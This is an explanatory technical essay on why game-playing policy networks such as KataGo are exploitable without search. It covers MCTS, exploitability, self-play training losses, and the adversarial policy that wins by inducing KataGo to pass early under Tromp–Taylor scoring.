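# Why game-playing neural networks are exploitable when they play without search

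## How a policy network chooses a move, with and without search

A policy network is a neural network that takes a game position and outputs a probability for each legal move. Programs with policy networks play Go, chess, poker and many video games. In the board games, they usually use the probabilities to guide a search through possible continuations, and choose a move when the search has finished. Without search, the program plays the raw policy, which means it runs the network once on the position and chooses a move directly from the probabilities.

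In Go, the raw policy of a strong program plays at roughly the level of a professional, but it has weaknesses that a much worse player can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents that win more than 99 per cent of their games against one such policy but lose to human amateurs. A policy can be both highly rated and exploitable because a rating measures average results against the usual opponents, while an opponent trained to beat the policy can steer the game towards the positions that the policy handles worst.

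Much of the evidence comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

### Two outputs from one network

Many current designs follow AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind presented in 2017 and that learned Go without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, write its network as a function f with adjustable parameters θ:

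(p, v) = fθ(s)

The input s consists of the current position, the seven positions before it and the colour to move. The policy output p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point of the board and one for passing. The value output v is a number between −1 (the player to move is certain to lose) and +1 (certain to win). One deep stack of layers processes this input, and two small sets of layers after it, the policy head and the value head, produce p and v. The first AlphaGo used a separate network to estimate the value.

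KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu that many of the experiments on exploitation use, has the same two outputs. Both programs learn from games against themselves (self-play). Training pulls p towards the moves chosen by the search and v towards the game's eventual result.

The network's policy p and its value output can disagree. The network computes p from the present position alone, without evaluating the positions the moves lead to. It can give a move a probability of 0.9 and then, on the position after that move, output a value close to certain defeat. A program that plays the raw policy doesn't detect this contradiction, because it never evaluates the second position before moving. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes playing the suggested moves out and evaluating the results as a check on whether the network misjudged them at first.

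### Playing from the probabilities alone

A program can turn p into a move in two ways. Greedy play takes the move with the highest probability, which is how Silver and colleagues tested the raw network of AlphaGo Zero. Sampled play draws a move at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a move with probability 0.2 comes up one time in five. A temperature parameter, τ, connects the two. The program raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as τ approaches 0 the probability of the most likely move approaches 1.

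The policy's errors affect play differently under the two rules. A greedy player never makes a mistake that its policy ranks second, however narrowly, but it makes a mistake ranked first every time the position arises. An opponent who has found that position can steer back to it in game after game. For a sampling player, small chances of a blunder add up over a game. Suppose the policy gives blunders a total probability of 1 per cent in every position. The player will almost certainly avoid them on any single move, but over 100 moves it will make at least one in about 63 games out of 100, since 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

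Randomness is useful in itself in games such as poker, where opponents can infer a player's cards if the player always plays the same cards the same way. In Go, both players see the whole board, so a perfect player could announce its replies in advance without losing anything. Being predictable therefore hurts a Go program only when the predictable move is bad.

Rotating or reflecting a Go board does not change the meaning of the position, but it can slightly change a network's output. When KataGo plays without search, it therefore runs the network on several of the eight possible orientations and averages the probabilities. This makes the policy more consistent but does not correct errors that all the orientations share.

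### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) looks ahead selectively. It builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves, adding one position at a time. Each addition is called a visit, and the number of visits per move is the usual measure of how much a program searches. With one visit, the program does no search. It evaluates only the root and chooses its move using p alone.

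A visit starts at the root. The program walks down the tree, and at each position on the way it takes the move with the highest score

Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n)

where the symbols have these meanings:

- Q is the average of all the value estimates so far collected beneath the move, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is;
- P is the prior, the probability that the policy output gave the move before any search;
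- N is the total number of visits so far to all the moves in that position;
- n is the number of visits so far to this particular move;
- c is a constant that sets how much weight the second term has.

The first term favours moves with a high average value so far. The second favours moves with a high prior but shrinks as a move's visit count n rises, so the priors dominate early in the search and the averages dominate later. The search applies the same rule at the opponent's turns with the values reversed, so it models an opponent who also picks good moves.

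The walk ends at a position that is not yet in the tree. There the program runs the network once. The value output v is the verdict on the position, and the policy output supplies the priors for the moves that lead on from it. The program then goes back up the path it came by, adds one to each n, and updates each Q so that it remains the mean of all the evaluations beneath. (The first AlphaGo also played positions out to the end with a fast, crude policy. AlphaGo Zero relies on v alone.)

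When the search has used up its visits, the program chooses among the moves at the root by visit count. It picks a move with probability proportional to n^(1/τ), where n is the move's visit count and τ is the temperature, as before. AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of its training games, for variety, and took the most-visited move when it played for strength. Choosing by visit count is safer than taking the highest Q, because one overestimate can give a barely explored move a high average, while a move collects many visits only if its average stays high. Some programs use other rules. For the matches in Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), KataGo used a "lower-confidence-bound" rule, which discounts a move's average according to how uncertain it is.

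An invented example shows when this procedure corrects a bad policy. A position has two moves, A, which loses, and B, which wins, but the policy gives A a prior of 0.99 and B a prior of 0.01. Set c = 1 and let an unvisited move start at Q = 0, as in AlphaGo Zero. Suppose first that the value output is correct, at −0.6 for positions after A and +0.6 for those after B. The first visit goes to A, whose score drops to −0.6 + 0.99 × 1/2, or about −0.1. B, still unvisited, scores 0.01, so the second visit goes to B. After eight visits, B has six and A has two, so the program plays B despite the policy's strong preference for A.

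Now suppose that the value output is also wrong and rates the positions after A at +0.6. A's score never falls below 0.6, while B's score grows only as 0.01·√N, so B does not get its first visit until A has had about 3,800. KataGo derives a starting value for unvisited moves from the parent position, so its exact count would differ. But in either program, a search that begins with a bad prior depends on the value output to correct it. If v is wrong in the same way as p, the search has to go deep enough under A to reach positions where v is right again.

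### How strong raw networks are

Players of Go and chess measure strength on the Elo scale, where only differences have meaning. A player who stands d points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which makes a lead of 200 points worth about three wins in four.

In an internal DeepMind tournament at five seconds a move, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. Its raw network, which evaluated one position per move and played the most probable move, was rated 3,055. That was slightly below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which searched using 176 graphics processors and had beaten the European champion Fan Hui, a professional, in 2015. By the Elo formula, taken literally, the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against AlphaGo Zero with search.

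Wang and colleagues estimate indirectly that the strongest KataGo network of 2022, playing without search, would rate about 2,738 on the website goratings.org, the level of a weak professional. They start from ELF OpenGo, an open reimplementation of DeepMind's method, which won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30 while searching 80,000 visits a move. They assume that it would beat the best living human, rated 3,845, at least nine times in ten, so they rate it at 4,245. A later ELF OpenGo network was about 150 points stronger, which puts it at 4,395. An early KataGo network matched that one, so they give it the same rating at the same amount of search. Cutting the early network's search from 80,000 visits to 1,600 lowers its rating by about 834 points, by extrapolation from games between KataGo networks. The 2022 network, without search, won 27 of 3,200 games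 against the early network at 1,600 visits, which puts it another 823 points lower.

A small amount of search makes the same network much stronger. Each playout adds one position to the search tree, so the number of playouts is close to the visit count. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 8 playouts per move, the network's rating is 3,063, about 325 points higher than without search, which would place it among the world's top 500 players. They judge it superhuman above 128 playouts. At 512, its rating reaches about 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human's.

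These estimates assume that ratings are transitive, so that x's advantage over z equals its advantage over y plus y's advantage over z. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends on this. The estimates are also anchored to a 20–0 record, which establishes only a win rate above 83 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Wang and colleagues have an independent check from KGS, an online Go server where no-search KataGo bots ranked among human players from the European top 100. But online ranks are also uncertain, because people play casually, some may be using a program, and a human can play a fixed bot repeatedly until something works. At one point in the main text of their paper, they call the raw network competitive with top professionals, which is more than the calculation in the appendix supports.

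The first few visits seem to add less strength per doubling than later ones. On the estimates above, going from no search to 8 playouts adds roughly 110 points per doubling, and going from 8 to 512 adds about 240. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) reports that doubling the search still adds around 200 points to its final network. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) attributes the slow start partly to the search needing some visits before it balances trying new moves with following up good ones.

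KataGo has improved since 2022. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) put the superhuman threshold for its December 2023 network at 64 visits. In May 2024 KataGo's developers released a larger type of network that they expected to be by far the strongest yet at an equal number of visits. Networks built on the transformer, the architecture behind large language models, followed in the summer of 2026. The commercial analysis service AI Sensei reports in *Transformers are here* that these networks give significantly stronger analysis at the same number of playouts. Since the search stayed the same size, the gain has to come from better network outputs, and the raw policy of a current KataGo is very probably stronger than 2,738. It is harder to say how much stronger, because these comparisons are between players that search.

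Some networks need more search than others to reach superhuman strength. Tseng and colleagues trained their own Go transformer, and their project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, estimates its rating at 3,877 with 32,768 visits per move, just short of superhuman.

*Derived metrics for the game of Go* compares the raw policy with the result of a 100,000-visit search, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. On average, a late KataGo network was closer to its own search than an early, smaller network was, but its largest discrepancies were more extreme. The comparison uses a small selection of games and does not directly test play against opponents who look for such positions.

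### Ratings and exploitability

A rating sums up results against a particular set of opponents, and rock-paper-scissors shows that it can be a poor guide to a player's worst case. In a pool of ten players where nine always play scissors and one always plays rock, a newcomer who always plays rock beats nine and draws with the tenth. That is a score of 95 per cent, which corresponds to a rating about 500 points above the pool. A second newcomer, who picks each sign at random with equal probability, scores 50 per cent on average against everybody and gets an average rating. However, an opponent who always plays paper will beat the first newcomer every time, while no opponent can do better than break even on average against the second.

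Game theory has exact terms for the difference. Write u(x, σ) for the average payoff to a player x against a fixed strategy σ. The best response to σ is the strategy that does best against it:

BR(σ) = argmax over x of u(x, σ)

The exploitability of σ is the amount by which that best response beats the value of the game, u*, which is what a player gets when both sides play perfectly:

exploitability(σ) = max over x of u(x, σ) − u*

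In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, u* is 0. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, while playing uniformly at random has an exploitability of 0. In Go, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and colours are assigned at random, u* is 0.5 and exploitability ranges from 0 to 0.5.

Nobody can compute the best response to a Go program, because the game has around 10^172 possible positions. But any opponent's win rate against the program gives a lower bound on its exploitability. If some player wins 99 per cent of its games against σ, the best response wins at least that often, so the exploitability of σ is at least 0.49.

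High exploitability alone doesn't show that a raw policy has an unusual weakness, because any much stronger player can produce it. The full AlphaGo Zero, with search, beats its own raw network almost every time, so the raw network's exploitability is almost 0.5 even without an opponent trained against it. Wang and colleagues therefore look for an opponent that wins without being stronger, as part of a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which their trained opponent beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the trained opponent. Ratings cannot represent such a cycle because they place all players on a single scale.

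An opponent trained only to beat one particular program produced a rock-paper-scissors cycle. This was somewhat unexpected among strong players, because Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that real games like Go become more transitive as skill increases, with such cycles mostly among beginners. Their argument may well hold for players who are all trying to play good Go. A milder form of the problem has appeared in Wu's project without any attacker. KataGo's *Extra Networks* lists a small network that its trainer seems to have tuned for head-to-head strength against superhuman opponents, with the warning that it "might be fragile" when it is behind or in unfamiliar situations.

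Wang and colleagues add a second criterion, how much computing power an attack uses. Perfect play in Go is infeasible, so every program must have weaknesses, and an attacker with enough computing power could win by training a better version of KataGo. If a player that is bad at Go wins with little computing power, that is evidence of a specific fault in the victim.

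## What training rewards in a policy, and what it barely penalises

The weaknesses of a raw policy come partly from how it learns. KataGo follows the training method of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Both programs train their policy and value outputs on self-play games to reduce the average prediction error over many positions. A serious error in a position that rarely occurs in self-play hardly changes that average, even if an opponent can reach the position in every game.

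### The loss function

For each training position, the program stores the share of visits that the search gave to each move, π, and the result of the game, z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. It then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

L = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + w‖θ‖²

The first term of the loss is the squared error of the value output v. The second is the cross-entropy between the policy output p and the search's visit shares π, which is the sum of −π(a) log p(a) over all legal moves a. The third, a regularisation term with weight w, adds a small penalty for large parameters so that the network is less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

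According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, KataGo's loss differs in using cross-entropy for the game result as well as for the policy, and it adds terms for predicting the opponent's reply, the final score and the final owner of each point. The ownership term links the error to the region of the board the network misjudged, whereas the game result is a single win or loss for some 200 moves. When Wu removed the ownership and score terms, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same rating.

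Both players in a self-play game are copies of the same program, so z records results between players that overlook the same things. More data does not remove this limitation of the value term. Suppose White can capture a large black group but misses the capture in 95 games out of 100. Black wins those 95 games and loses the other five, for an average result of +0.9, so v = 0.9 minimises the squared error. That estimate is accurate for self-play but badly wrong against an opponent who has learned the capture.

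The policy term is smallest when the network's move probabilities, p, equal the search's, π. At each position, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a move's score (the number that the network converts into a probability) is p(a) − π(a). Training therefore corrects the score in proportion to the gap between the two probabilities, and the move's effect on the result of the game influences the correction only through π.

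If the network fails to distinguish several positions, the best it can do is output the average of their targets. For example, a defensive move might be essential in one of 100 such positions and a waste of time in the other 99. If the search gets all of them right, the network minimises its average loss by giving the defensive move a probability of 1 per cent in every position. Greedy play then never defends, even where it must. In the Go Magic interview, Wu gives this kind of explanation for KataGo's trouble with groups of stones that form a loop. Such groups are rare in its training games, and Wu says the network applies patterns to them that hold for ordinary groups.

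A low probability for an important move does less damage when a search follows, because the search may still examine the move. The network's training suits use with a search. A comment in the forum discussion *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer* points out that some types of move are worth searching every time because they occasionally turn out to be excellent, even though they usually fail. A policy that gives such a move a probability of 10 per cent can guide a search well. But if the program samples directly from the same policy, it will play the move one time in ten, mostly in positions where it fails.

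### How search improves the training target

Visit shares are useful targets because search usually improves on the policy that guides it. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what the improvement consists of. Let q(a) be the search's average value for move a, N the total number of visits and |A| the number of legal moves, and define

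λ = c·√N / (|A| + N)

where c is the constant from the search rule. They show that the visit shares approximate the distribution y that maximises

qᵀy − λ·KL(p, y)

The first part is the average value of a move drawn from y. The second part is a penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for moving away from the prior p. The search's output is a compromise between the best moves it has found and the policy it started with. Choosing y = p would make the penalty zero, so the maximising y must have an average value at least as high as p's. The visit shares are therefore approximately a policy improvement. As N grows, λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, and the prior matters less.

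The exact solution is

y(a) = λ·p(a) / (α − q(a))

with α set so that the probabilities sum to 1. The earlier example of the losing move A (prior 0.99) and the winning move B (prior 0.01) shows how good the approximation is. With correct values of −0.6 and +0.6, B received six of the first eight visits, or 75 per cent. At that point λ is about 0.28, and the formula gives B a probability of 77 per cent. After 800 visits, λ is about 0.035 and B's probability is 97 per cent. If the network trains on that target, it learns to reverse its preference.

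But the improvement is only as good as the values in q. If the value output wrongly rates A at +0.6 as well, then q(a) is the same for both moves, and the solution is y = p. The target matches the existing policy, so the loss contains no correction. Wu mentions that the search rule has the same property, since visits are roughly proportional to the priors when all values are equal. An error that the policy and value outputs share can therefore persist through any number of training steps, until the search goes deep enough to expose it or the results of self-play games correct v.

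Short searches also produce poor targets. Grill and colleagues point out that a move can rise in the target only if the search visits it at least once, and that a good move discovered late may need many more visits before its share reflects its value. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a chess network from scratch in two and a half days on a machine with eight graphics processors. With this network, a 600-visit search chose the same move as a 10,000-visit search in only 72.4 per cent of positions. Many of the disagreements may be between moves of similar value, but a policy that copied its 600-visit targets perfectly would still copy the mistakes among them.

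### Three worked examples

These examples use invented numbers to compare the training loss with the damage in play. In (a) and (b), the position has one safe move and one losing move, and the training target puts all its probability on the safe move.

If a policy gives a losing move a probability of 2 per cent and the correct move the other 98 per cent, the cross-entropy for that position is −ln 0.98, or about 0.02 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A player who samples from this policy and faces 30 such decisions in a game has a 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45 per cent, chance of choosing a losing move at least once. Cutting the 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent would lower that chance to about 3 per cent, but it would reduce the cross-entropy by less than 0.02 nats per position.

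If a policy gives the losing move a probability of 51 per cent and the safe move 49 per cent, its training loss on that position is −ln 0.49, or about 0.71 nats. When one training position in 10,000 is like this, the average loss rises by only 0.00007 nats. But a greedy player, which always plays the most probable move, loses every time the position arises. Reversing the two probabilities would make it choose the safe move every time, but would lower the average loss by only about 0.000004 nats.

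(c) Both moves now win, but the search still happens to put the whole target on the first. A policy with 49 per cent on the first move and 51 per cent on the second has the same loss of 0.71 nats as in (b), though its choice makes no difference to the game. A harmless mismatch can even add much more loss than a fatal one. If the target is split equally between two winning moves and the policy gives them 98 and 2 per cent, the loss is about 1.27 nats above its minimum, more than 60 times the loss from the 2 per cent blunder in (a).

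The targets partly reflect how bad a move is, because the search visits terrible moves less often than slightly inferior ones. With two moves, equal priors, c = 1 and 800 visits, Grill and colleagues' formula gives the worse move about 15 per cent of the probability if its value is 0.1 lower than the other's, and about 1.4 per cent if its value is 1.2 lower. The second mistake loses 12 times as much value, but its target probability is only about 13 percentage points lower.

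Braun found that a network's average loss and its playing strength do not always improve together. In one of his training runs, the program kept getting stronger after the network's accuracy at predicting moves in a fixed set of positions had largely stopped improving. In another experiment, he let the program vary the amount of search by position. The resulting targets agreed better with a deep search, with about the same average computation, but the networks trained on them were roughly 60 to 100 Elo points weaker than comparable networks.

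Training can fix an error that adds little to the average, because it rewards even a tiny improvement if the network does not get worse elsewhere. KataGo's original main run produced about 241 million training samples, so a type of position that makes up one in 10,000 of them would appear about 24,000 times, which may well be enough to correct an error. A type that makes up one in 100 million would appear two or three times. Errors are more likely to last in positions as rare as this, or where correcting them would make the network less accurate on common positions.

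### Average-case and worst-case objectives

Apart from the regularisation term, AlphaZero and KataGo minimise an average

E over s ~ D of L(s)

where L(s) is the loss on position s and D is the distribution of positions in recent self-play games. A player who wants to be safe against every opponent has a different objective:

max over σ of min over x of u(σ, x)

Here σ is the player's strategy, x is the opponent's, and u(σ, x) is the average payoff to σ. The player picks the σ with the highest worst-case payoff, which is its payoff against the x that hurts it most. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, that strategy has zero exploitability.

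The average loss is taken over positions from self-play (D), whereas in the worst case the opponent helps to choose the positions. Suppose that games last 200 moves and that the position in example (b) comes up at most once per game. At a frequency of one position in 10,000, it appears in one game in 50. An opponent who reaches it in every game makes it 50 times as common. Even then, it adds only 0.71/200, or about 0.0036 nats, to the average loss over those games, but a greedy player loses all of them, however well the policy predicts the other 199 moves.

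Self-play protects a program against some opponents. Wang and colleagues expect it to remove most weaknesses that are easy to find, because one copy will find them and the other will learn to respond. It is much less effective when both copies misjudge the same position. If the value output rates the exploiting line as bad for the attacker, the attacking copy gives that line few visits and rarely plays it, so the positions that would correct the error stay rare in the training data.

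### Why self-play theory gives no guarantee

Some idealised forms of self-play lead to unexploitable strategies. The classic example is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. In each round, a player finds the best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies, then adds that response to its own average. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the exploitability of these averages approaches zero in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Wang and colleagues cite such results as a reason to hope that self-play would make a program robust.

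Rock-paper-scissors shows why the averaging matters. A player who always learns the best response to the latest version of itself goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and never improves. In fictitious play, the player repeats each sign for longer and longer runs, but the overall shares of the three signs approach one third each. The latest choice is still a single sign that an opponent could beat every time, so only the average over the whole history becomes safe.

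The training of AlphaZero and KataGo departs from the conditions of the proof in several ways. It does not produce an average of all past strategies. By the end of KataGo's main run, training drew on a window of about 22 million recent samples, roughly 9 per cent of the total. KataGo does average the parameters of a few recent networks, but this smooths the training and does not mix their strategies. Training also moves the network a little towards the output of a limited search instead of computing a best response. In KataGo's main run, a new network replaced the old one if it won at least 100 of 200 games against it, which tests strength against one opponent and not exploitability.

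Self-play in practice also differs from the theory in the positions it covers. An exact best response takes account of every position that either player could reach, including those that neither currently has any reason to enter. Self-play trains the network on the positions that arise in its games and relies on it to generalise to the rest, which in a game as large as Go means nearly all of them. The proof also applies only in the limit of infinitely many rounds, and every real training run is finite.

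Go has an optimal strategy that is predictable, so it does not force players into the kind of cycle that rock-paper-scissors does. A program that stored every position separately and kept updating all of them by exact look-ahead would find such a strategy. Networks are exploitable in Go because training covers too few positions and they approximate the rest. In games such as poker, averaging also matters because good play needs some randomness.

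When the first version of the attack on KataGo appeared in 2022, a critic on Twitter objected that it was not news. The critic wrote that textbooks on multi-agent systems already explained that simple self-play can leave a policy exploitable, and that researchers had been working on less exploitable methods for decades. The team replied that a specialist in multi-agent systems might well be unsurprised, but that most of the machine-learning experts they had asked beforehand expected the attack to fail. They thought the limits of self-play should be common knowledge because it was still widely used and had produced some of the field's best-known successes, including AlphaZero and OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2.

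The critic was right that no theorem guaranteed KataGo would be unexploitable. But the theory doesn't predict how large the remaining weaknesses will be or how hard they are to find. It was compatible with a KataGo that only a stronger Go player could beat, and Czarnecki and colleagues' claim that real games become more transitive at high levels of skill gave some reason to expect that. It took an experiment to show that a player who loses to amateurs could beat KataGo consistently. The published paper discusses the earlier work on self-play and suggests several of the alternative methods as possible defences.

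### What KataGo's exploration methods add

KataGo does not simply repeat its favourite moves in training. Before a full search in self-play, it mixes random noise into the priors at the root:

P = 0.75·P_raw + 0.25·η

The noise η is a set of random weights, one for each legal move, that sum to 1. It comes from a Dirichlet distribution with settings that put most of the weight on relatively few moves when many are legal. When the value output overrates the losing move A, the search first tries the winning move B, which has a prior of 0.01, after about 3,800 visits. If the noise gives B a weight of 0.2, B's prior rises to 0.0575 and the search first tries it after about 140 visits, which is within the range of a training search. Such a draw is unusual, because with 300 legal moves the average weight per move is 1/300.

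Wu noticed that even a good move could drop out of the search if its first evaluation was poor. KataGo therefore gives every root move that has had at least one visit a minimum number of "forced playouts":

n_forced = √(2·P·N)

With P = 0.0575 and N = 600, the minimum is about eight visits. Most moves that get forced visits are bad, and eight visits out of 600 would teach the policy to play such a move more than 1 per cent of the time. Target pruning prevents this. Before the program stores the visit shares, it subtracts forced visits that the ordinary search rule would not have made, and it drops any move left with a single visit.

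Pruning directly helps a policy that plays without search because it reduces the small probabilities on bad moves that cause trouble in example (a). Forced playouts and pruning together also speed up learning, since a test run without them needed about 1.25 times as much training to reach the same rating. Wu measured these gains in games between networks from his own training runs, so they show an increase in strength but not in resistance to an opponent trained to find weaknesses.

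*Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel*, which redesigns several parts of AlphaZero's search, points out that searching with a noisy prior is not guaranteed to improve the policy. Under the formula of Grill and colleagues, the result is at least as good as the noisy prior, but that prior may be worse than the original policy.

More seriously, the noise acts on one move at a time, while an exploit may need a sequence of moves that the program rates as bad. If exploration has a 5 per cent chance of choosing each of ten such moves, it produces the whole sequence about once in ten trillion attempts. The noise also applies only at the root, so it does not help the search find surprising replies further down the tree. In KataGo's main run, only a quarter of the turns got a full search, and the rest got a quick search with the noise switched off.

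The 2019 version of KataGo drew its training samples uniformly from recent data. Later versions use "policy surprise weighting", which Braun describes as making a position appear more often when the search's target disagrees with the network's prior. Braun uses a similar method for chess, choosing 70 per cent of samples according to surprise, up to a cap, and 30 per cent uniformly. If priority were proportional to surprise and the average surprise were 0.1 nats, the position in example (b), with its 0.71-nat error, would appear about five times as often as under uniform sampling.

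Giving surprising positions extra weight helps with errors that the search has already detected. If the search makes the same mistake as the policy, the surprise is zero and the position gets no extra weight. Positions that never occur in self-play can't be reweighted at all. Braun notes that surprise can also come from noise in the search or from old targets, so he still spreads part of the weight uniformly.

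Starting games from unusual positions changes the training distribution more directly. In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, Trudeau and Bowling (2023) tested Go-Exploit, which begins self-play games from an archive of earlier positions. This sped up learning, and adding KataGo's forced playouts and target pruning sped it up further. Braun starts about half of his games from archived positions where the search found several plausible moves, then plays one that the original game did not try. He favours positions where the search substantially corrected the value estimate. Both methods spread training over a wider range of positions, but the archives still come from the program's own games, and Braun's selection depends on the search detecting an error in the value estimate. KataGo's developers went further in December 2022, when they began starting a small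 fraction of games from positions in a known attack.

### Risk-sensitive objectives

Training could also give more weight to bad outcomes instead of minimising a plain average. One common measure that does this is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at the 5 per cent level is the average loss over the worst 5 per cent of cases. Each of those cases counts 20 times as much as in the ordinary average, so if the position in example (b) is among them, it has the weight of one position in 500.

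CVaR at the 5 per cent level equals the highest average loss that could result from changing how often each case occurs, as long as no case becomes more than 20 times as common. An opponent who can force a position in every game when it normally arises in one game in 50 makes it 50 times as common, which is more than this CVaR protects against. A position that normally arises in one game in a million becomes a million times as common. If the position never arises in training, reweighting the training data cannot add it.

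Judging a policy by the worst 5 per cent of its game results does not help in self-play. One of the two copies loses each game that isn't drawn, so the worst 5 per cent are all losses for good and bad policies alike.

Risk-sensitive training can therefore make a policy more careful about bad luck in the games it already plays. To prepare the policy for an opponent who changes which games it plays, training has to include such opponents or approximate their effect. Wang and colleagues suggest counterfactual regret minimisation, an equilibrium method from poker, and training against varied populations of agents. They think the population methods may be more robust than ordinary self-play but would need more computing power.

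## KataGo tricked into passing when it plays without search

KataGo's raw policy sometimes passes when it is far ahead on the board but has not yet secured its points. An opponent who passes in reply ends the game and wins. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversarial policy that causes this in almost every game. Their 2023 revision added new measurements and a second attack, and changed "Professional-Level" in the title to "Superhuman".

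The victim, called Latest, was the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time. Playing without search, it lost 1,047 of 1,048 games to the best version of the adversary. Training the adversary took about 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

### How the scoring rule makes the pass fatal

The games used Tromp–Taylor rules, which a computer can apply without any judgement about the position. After two passes in a row, each player gets one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point in a region that touches only their stones. An empty region that touches both colours counts for neither player. White gets 6.5 extra points, called komi, for moving second.

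Before they count, human players agree which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them from capture, and remove those stones from the board. If they disagree, they play on. Tromp–Taylor rules have no such step, so a player who wants credit for a region has to capture the enemy stones in it before the game ends.

In an invented final position, the choice of scoring rules changes the winner. Black holds a corner with 30 stones around 60 empty points. White has 50 stones and controls the rest of the board, which also contains 211 connected empty points and ten scattered black stones. Humans would remove the ten stones, and White would win 277.5 to 90. Under Tromp–Taylor rules the ten stones stay on the board, so the 211 empty points touch both colours and count for neither player. Black then wins with 100 points (30 + 60 + 10) to White's 56.5 (50 + 6.5 komi).

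White could have avoided this by playing on and capturing the ten stones. Under these rules, a stone scores the same as an empty point of territory, so White would have lost no points by filling its own area to capture them.

KataGo's version of the rules makes one exception, removing enemy stones before scoring if they lie in territory surrounded by "pass-alive" groups. A group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even if its owner passed for the rest of the game. This is much stricter than what Go players usually mean by a living group. A large, loosely surrounded area normally fails the test, because an opponent with unlimited free moves could capture the stones around it.

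### Training against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues' attacker plays one side of an ordinary game, in which it can only place stones or pass. It can run the victim's network on any position and read the output, but it cannot see the network's parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this much access.

The attack assumes that the victim is frozen, so it does not learn from its defeats. Adam Gleave, one of the paper's two lead authors, defended the work on Reddit but found the objection to this assumption more compelling than some others, since many real systems might be able to learn from being exploited.

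The adversary trains through "victim-play", an adaptation of the AlphaZero method. It plays against the frozen KataGo instead of itself and learns only from the positions where it is the adversary's turn. It therefore learns to beat KataGo without learning to imitate it.

The adversary's search also has to change, because ordinary MCTS assumes that the opponent picks good moves. Its simulations would have KataGo capture the scattered stones, so the plan of scattering them would score poorly. The modified search chooses the adversary's moves by the usual selection rule, but at KataGo's turns it runs KataGo's network and samples a move from the network's probabilities. If the network gives passing a probability of 0.9 in some position, about nine in ten simulated continuations from there begin with a pass, and the resulting wins raise the average value of the adversary's plan.

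Wang and colleagues call this method A-MCTS-S, where the S stands for sampling. When it averages values, it leaves out positions where KataGo is to move, unless the game is over, presumably because the adversary's network was not trained on them. When KataGo plays without search, the method simulates it almost exactly. The simulation omits only KataGo's averaging over rotated and reflected boards, and including that could take up to eight times as much computation.

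The adversary's network starts from random parameters, partly because the attacker has no access to KataGo's. Wang and colleagues also expected a random start to encourage the adversary to look for weaknesses, whereas a copy of KataGo might just get better at Go. The adversary's network is small, and one evaluation takes about 2 per cent of the computation that Latest needs.

An adversary that starts out playing randomly loses practically every game against Latest, which makes it hard to start learning. KataGo's extra training targets, such as the final owner of each point, help because they carry information even in lost games. Wang and colleagues also trained the adversary against easier opponents first. It played six networks that the KataGo project had published from throughout its training history, starting with checkpoint 127, the strongest KataGo network with 20 blocks of layers, and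 finishing with Latest, which has 40. The adversary moved to the next network once it was winning more than half of its games.

The whole process took about 92,000 games and the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor. KataGo's training took about 57 million games and the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on the same processor, assuming that its later training data took at least as much computation per sample as its earlier data.

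The adversary searches before it moves, with 600 visits in training, while its victim here does not search at all. This gives the adversary an advantage, but it is still not good at Go in general, since amateurs beat it.

### A confident forecast one move before the loss

In a typical game, the adversary surrounds a corner and lets KataGo take the rest of the board. The adversary then places stones in KataGo's area that KataGo could easily capture. KataGo passes before capturing them, and the adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

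Wang and colleagues examined 250 games against Latest without search. Latest passed and lost in 247 games and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move in every game, its estimated chance of winning was above 99.5 per cent, although it won only 1.2 per cent of the games. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move from losing by 86.3 points.

The policy and value outputs are therefore wrong at the same time. Passing would be reasonable if KataGo really were more than 100 points ahead, so the value output does not reveal the policy's mistake.

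The adversary's much smaller network judged the same games accurately. On the adversary's second-to-last move, its network had a mean squared error of 3.18, against 49,742 for KataGo's network. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 1.8 and 223 points. The adversary predicted that it would win 98.6 per cent of the games, and it won 98.8 per cent. So a neural network can learn to evaluate these positions if it trains on enough of them.

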